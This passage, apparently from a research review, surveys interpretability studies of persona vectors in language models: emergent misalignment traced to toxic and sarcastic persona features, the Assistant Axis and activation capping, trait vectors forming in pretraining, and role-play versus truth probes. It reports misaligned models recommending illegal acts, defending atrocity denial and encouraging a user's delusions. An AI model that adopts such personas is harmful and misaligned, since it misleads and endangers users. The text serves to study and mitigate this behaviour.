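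Six of the other nine features relate to sarcasm, such as satirical bad advice or scathing reviews. Different features produced different misconduct. The toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while one of the sarcasm features did cause factual errors. No fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour matched that of any single feature. This looks more like a mixture of several tendencies than one malicious character, and a model that gives absurd advice may partly be continuing a satirical genre.

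Wang and colleagues suggest that pretraining creates many personas, and that fine-tuning on bad examples amplifies the personas that make those examples more probable. Some of their support comes from o3-mini, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. When they rewarded it for incorrect answers, it became misaligned, and its reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona. Because a reward is a score that carries little information, they suspect that training drew on something the model already represented.

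Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the origin of persona features in four models with public weights. Steering with a single feature made as many as 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned, and could return misaligned models almost to normal. The team searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. A model could have learned from such stories what villains are like, or only which words tend to appear together in them. Researchers would have to train a model without the stories to find out whether they are needed for these features to form.

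### The assistant among 275 roles

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) asked how the default assistant compares with the other characters a model can play. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, including editor, jester and ghost. For each role, each model answered 240 questions under five prompts. They averaged the model's activations over the answers in which it took on the role, then looked for the directions along which these averages differed most.

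The main direction was much the same in all three models, with the roles' positions along it correlating above 0.92. Bards and ghosts were at one end, and consultants and reviewers were at the other, with the default assistant close to that extreme. Lu and colleagues subtracted the average for all the roles from the average for the default assistant and named the result the Assistant Axis.

Steering along the axis changed how fully a model adopted a role. When Qwen was told to be an economist and asked where it came from, it normally replied that it was a language model developed in China. When the team steered it away from the assistant end, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose. Steering toward the assistant end made the models less likely to give harmful answers when a prompt assigned them a harmful persona.

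A gentler intervention, activation capping, raises activations to a typical value on the axis only when they fall below it. It reduced harmful replies to such prompts by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of ability. Anthropic describes a simulated conversation in which Qwen came to encourage a user's delusions about having awakened it. When the researchers replayed the same user messages with capping, the model hedged instead, so the change to the activations must have caused the difference.

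Lu and colleagues also followed the models through simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each of four subjects. The models stayed near the assistant end when they helped with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI.

The content of the user's latest message predicted the model's position well (R² between 0.53 and 0.77) but predicted the change since the previous reply poorly (R² of 0.10). Lu and colleagues conclude that the latest message matters more than the model's earlier position. However, their analysis used only the message as a predictor. Testing whether "drift" is a lasting mood that builds up slowly would require checking whether adding the model's earlier position improves the prediction.

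Position on the axis is also a poor measure of malice. The team first had Qwen answer a harmless question in a role, then made a harmful request. The further the first answer was from the assistant end, the more often the model complied, but the correlation ranged from only 0.39 to 0.52 across the models they tested. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon complied more often. The axis seems to measure how far a model has moved from its usual role, and something else must determine which role it has entered.

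### Before post-training

If post-training only selects among existing characters, trait directions should be present in the base model. Lu and colleagues took the assistant axis from the chat versions of Gemma and a slightly older Llama and used it to steer the base versions as they continued phrases such as "My job is to". When steered towards the assistant end, the base models wrote more often about supportive professions such as therapist or consultant, and less often about a religious purpose. The assistant character therefore seems to come partly from helpful people in the training text.

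The team also ran Gemma's base version on the answers that its chat version had written in the various roles, and found nearly identical main directions. This is weaker evidence because both versions processed the same text, so the directions may reflect the text more than any character the base model would produce.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues traced four traits through 17 saved copies of OLMo-3, a 7-billion-weight model whose developers published its intermediate stages. A base model doesn't reliably follow instructions, so they described a character called Alex who means to cause harm, and had the model continue a passage about what Alex would do with a neighbour's lost wallet. They could extract trait vectors after about 0.22% of pretraining. Vectors from early copies could still steer the finished chat model, which suggests that post-training had not replaced those directions.

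Pretraining is so long that 0.22% of it is still billions of tokens, so the vectors' early appearance doesn't mean they are almost innate. Steering towards evil reached roughly its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while steering towards humour barely worked even at the end of pretraining. The researchers attribute the difference to evil being "shallow and ubiquitous online", whereas humour requires more skill with language. They also note that their method needs fairly fluent text, so the directions may form earlier than they can detect.

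The early vectors are rough versions of the later ones. Their cosine similarity to the final vectors starts at about 0.3, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular, so the resemblance is real, but the vectors are still about 73 degrees apart. The passages used to make the evil vector also changed, with cruelty for pleasure becoming more common early in pretraining.

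A vector made from descriptions of Alex also worked when the model was writing dialogue or a story, so it was not tied to the format of the text that produced it. In dialogue, it raised the average evil score by 21.5 points out of 100, from near zero. The main results also held for a second model, Apertus-8B, except that its evil vectors from before 13 trillion tokens of training had almost no effect on the finished chat version.

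### Playing Darwin without believing him

A model that plays Aristotle will write that the Sun goes round the Earth. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested whether such role-play also changes what the model internally treats as true. The study used ten historical figures, including Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five general types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, it included 120 false claims that the person would have believed, such as that light travels through an invisible "luminiferous aether", and 120 false claims on similar topics that the person would have rejected.

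To measure what the model treats as true, they trained a probe on 800 true and 800 false statements. They scaled its output so that false statements average 0 and true ones 1. They also tested behaviour by writing a false claim into the model's first reply and continuing the conversation. In one test the user objected, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In the other, the user asked a question whose answer depended on the claim.

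The researchers compared several ways of giving Llama 3.3 70B a persona. The lightest were a system prompt and a list of up to 32 biographical facts. Persona fine-tuning used 300 replies in character. Character training went further by teaching the model to prefer replies in character to its usual ones, then training it on self-descriptions written as the character. For comparison, they made a misaligned model by training it on bad medical advice.

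| Training | Movement of false claims towards "true" | Defended when challenged | Later answer fits the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.124 | 62% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The first two rows concern beliefs from the persona's period. In the last row, 0.28 is the average for statements that deny historical atrocities or praise the people behind them, but the two behavioural figures cover 390 false statements from 13 categories, including plain errors such as "Paris is the capital city of Germany". The 56% therefore doesn't measure how often the model defends atrocities.

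The 0.124 also measures something slightly different from the 0.05. It is how much more the period beliefs moved than the claims the persona would have rejected, at an earlier layer of the network. At the later layer, the same comparison gives 0.201 for character training and −0.029 for persona fine-tuning, so character training still scores higher. The later layer is also more reliable, because a probe trained on plain text still worked there on statements in chat format, but did no better than chance around the earlier layer.

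A model fine-tuned to speak as Darwin answered questions about its identity in character 98% of the time, but it usually gave up Darwin's mistaken beliefs after a single mild objection, often while still speaking as Darwin. It defended 65% of the true claims that Darwin would have accepted, so it wasn't simply giving way to every challenge. Fine-tuning can therefore produce a convincing persona while leaving the model's representation of truth almost unchanged.

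The model may still have a representation of Darwin. To play him well, it has to distinguish what Darwin believed from what is true. Sturgeon and colleagues found a direction that separated period beliefs from rejected claims with 95% accuracy, and it was almost exactly perpendicular to the direction for truth. But this direction might partly track how old-fashioned a claim sounds. A prompt about Darwin could also bring up Victorian phrases, and an objection in modern English could bring back modern ones.

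Some of the persona's effect came from the general historical setting. When the prompt contained 32 facts about the right person, the truth scores of period beliefs fell by 0.88 less than those of rejected claims, on the probe's original scale. This gap was 0.67 with facts about other historical people and 0.33 with unrelated encyclopedia-style facts. However, these measurements come from Llama's less reliable earlier layer. In the smaller Qwen 3 8B, only facts about the right person produced a positive gap.

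Character training also affected Qwen's truth scores less than Llama's (0.089 compared with 0.201). One would expect this if larger models took on characters more deeply, but the two models come from different developers and differ in many ways besides size.

The misaligned Llama differs in that its truth scores changed most for atrocity denial and hardly moved for plain facts, even though its training was about medicine. The amount of training doesn't explain this. The researchers trained another model to be Ada Lovelace on the same number of examples, 7,049. Its truth scores for false claims moved by 0.17, compared with 0.44 for the misaligned model, and it defended only 3% of those claims, compared with 46%.

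Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that role-play selects a character while emergent misalignment partly reshapes the model's worldview. The behavioural tests don't establish this, because the misaligned models also defended plain factual errors at high rates, even though Llama's truth scores for such errors had hardly moved. Llama defended true statements less often (35%) than false ones (56%). A model that had learned to give wrong answers would also defend falsehoods and abandon truths when challenged, whatever it represented as true.

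### Big Five directions and a failure of steering

Most of these studies use traits that are expressed strongly and obviously, such as evil. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, looked for the Big Five traits in Llama 3.3 70B. They had the model fill in a 50-item questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters and explain every answer. They then gave the model these explanations as character descriptions, asked it ordinary questions, and looked for a direction in its activations that matched each trait score.

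A good fit to these data means little. Each trait has ten items rated from 1 to 5, so there are at most 41 possible totals, and the researchers averaged the activations of all characters with the same total. They were fitting thousands of adjustable numbers to at most 41 points, which nearly always allows a perfect fit. The directions also separated adjectives at opposite ends of each trait, which had not been used in the fitting. This is better evidence, although word associations are strongest for adjectives.

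Frising and Balcells tested steering by asking the model to choose the five statements that suited it best from a list of ten, half outgoing and half reserved. Steering along one of the extraversion directions moved its choices steadily from reserved to outgoing. But when the prompt described an outgoing character, steering had no effect at any strength they tried. Steering also made little visible difference to the model's answers to open questions, such as one about a difficult decision.

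If extraversion were a single state that governed behaviour, changing it should affect a story about a hard decision as well as a questionnaire. The failure to affect both is therefore evidence against these particular directions being the cause of the trait. It is weaker evidence against the general idea, because the researchers intervened only at the last token of the prompt, whereas Lu and colleagues intervened at every token. The model can keep attending to the character description as it writes, and a single intervention may not be enough to counteract that. The researchers also note that each direction is an average over many characters and many kinds of outgoing behaviour, so it may not match anything the model uses.

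### From control to depth

Several of these findings come from interventions, while others only show that two things vary together:

| Study | Found by intervening | Found by correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Adding or subtracting a vector changes the trait | The vector is active before an answer that shows the trait |
| Wang and colleagues | Steering the toxic persona feature causes or suppresses misalignment | The feature separates misaligned models from aligned ones |
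| Lu and colleagues | Steering and capping change role-play and harmful replies | Position on the axis varies with the topic and with later harm |
| Moskvoretskii and colleagues | Early vectors steer the finished model | Early and late vectors have similar directions |
| Sturgeon and colleagues | Different kinds of training change truth scores by different amounts | Claims with higher truth scores are more often defended |
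| Frising and Balcells | Steering changes forced choices but not open answers | Directions separate opposite adjectives |

The interventions make it hard to argue that every harmful or flattering reply depends on a separate link. But a direction can control behaviour and still encode only an association. The program that counted words near "smiled", "helped" and "sneered" recorded "gentle" 4, 3 and 0 times and "spiteful" 0, 3 and 4 times. Subtracting the second list from the first gives a tiny persona vector of 4, 0 and −4. Suppose "elderly" has counts of 2, 3 and 2. Adding half the vector changes these to 4, 3 and 0, so the program predicts the same behaviour for an elderly character as for a gentle one. The vector steers the program's predictions even though the program contains only counts of nearby words.

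Those who think models represent traits more deeply can reply that real persona vectors change whole answers on unfamiliar subjects and carry over from descriptions to dialogue. Wang and colleagues also report that many of their features stay active over long passages, and that the individual words that activate them often have no obvious connection to the concept. The features are therefore unlikely to respond only to a short list of trigger words, but they might still respond to a genre, such as satire or crime fiction.

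Steering can't show whether a trait direction is shallow, because it tests how the direction affects behaviour, not what activates it in ordinary use. To test that, researchers would need texts in which wording and character conflict. If a kindness vector responded to a con artist's good manners, it would be shallow even if it steered the model well. Geng and colleagues' trait directions may have produced this kind of error for Little John.

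Truth probes raise a related problem. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may track how coherent or likely a statement is instead of whether the model treats it as true. Claims about the aether were once common in print, so we might expect a probe that tracks likelihood to score them above false claims that nobody believed. But before any role-play, the probe gave both kinds of claim nearly the same scores, which is some evidence against this possibility.

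For the misaligned models, it is harder to rule out that the probe tracks likelihood rather than truth, because bad training may make the model more likely to write atrocity denial. The shift isn't a by-product of retraining the probe, since the original model's probe showed an even larger one, but a likelihood probe could show it too. The truth score is also only weakly linked to behaviour. Among models with persona fine-tuning, it accounted for only about 4% of the variation in which claims they defended (*r* = 0.21). Steering the truth direction during role-play would show whether it affects how firmly a model stands by a claim.

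The methods may also bias the results towards the conclusion that training reuses old characters. Wang and colleagues built their stock of features from GPT-4o's pretraining text, so they could describe the effects of fine-tuning only in terms of what pretraining had already produced. A new representation, or thousands of tiny changes to separate links, would be much harder to find this way. Wang and colleagues recognise part of the problem, and warn that longer training may change a model so much that researchers need other tools.

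The best evidence offered for a link between the old feature and the new misbehaviour is that subtracting the feature suppresses the misbehaviour. But steering the model strongly enough away from villainous characters might suppress harmful answers whatever their cause. A more demanding experiment would block all ten features throughout fine-tuning and test whether broad misalignment still developed. If it did, the network would have another route to the same behaviour, and the toxic persona would be only the easiest route to find.
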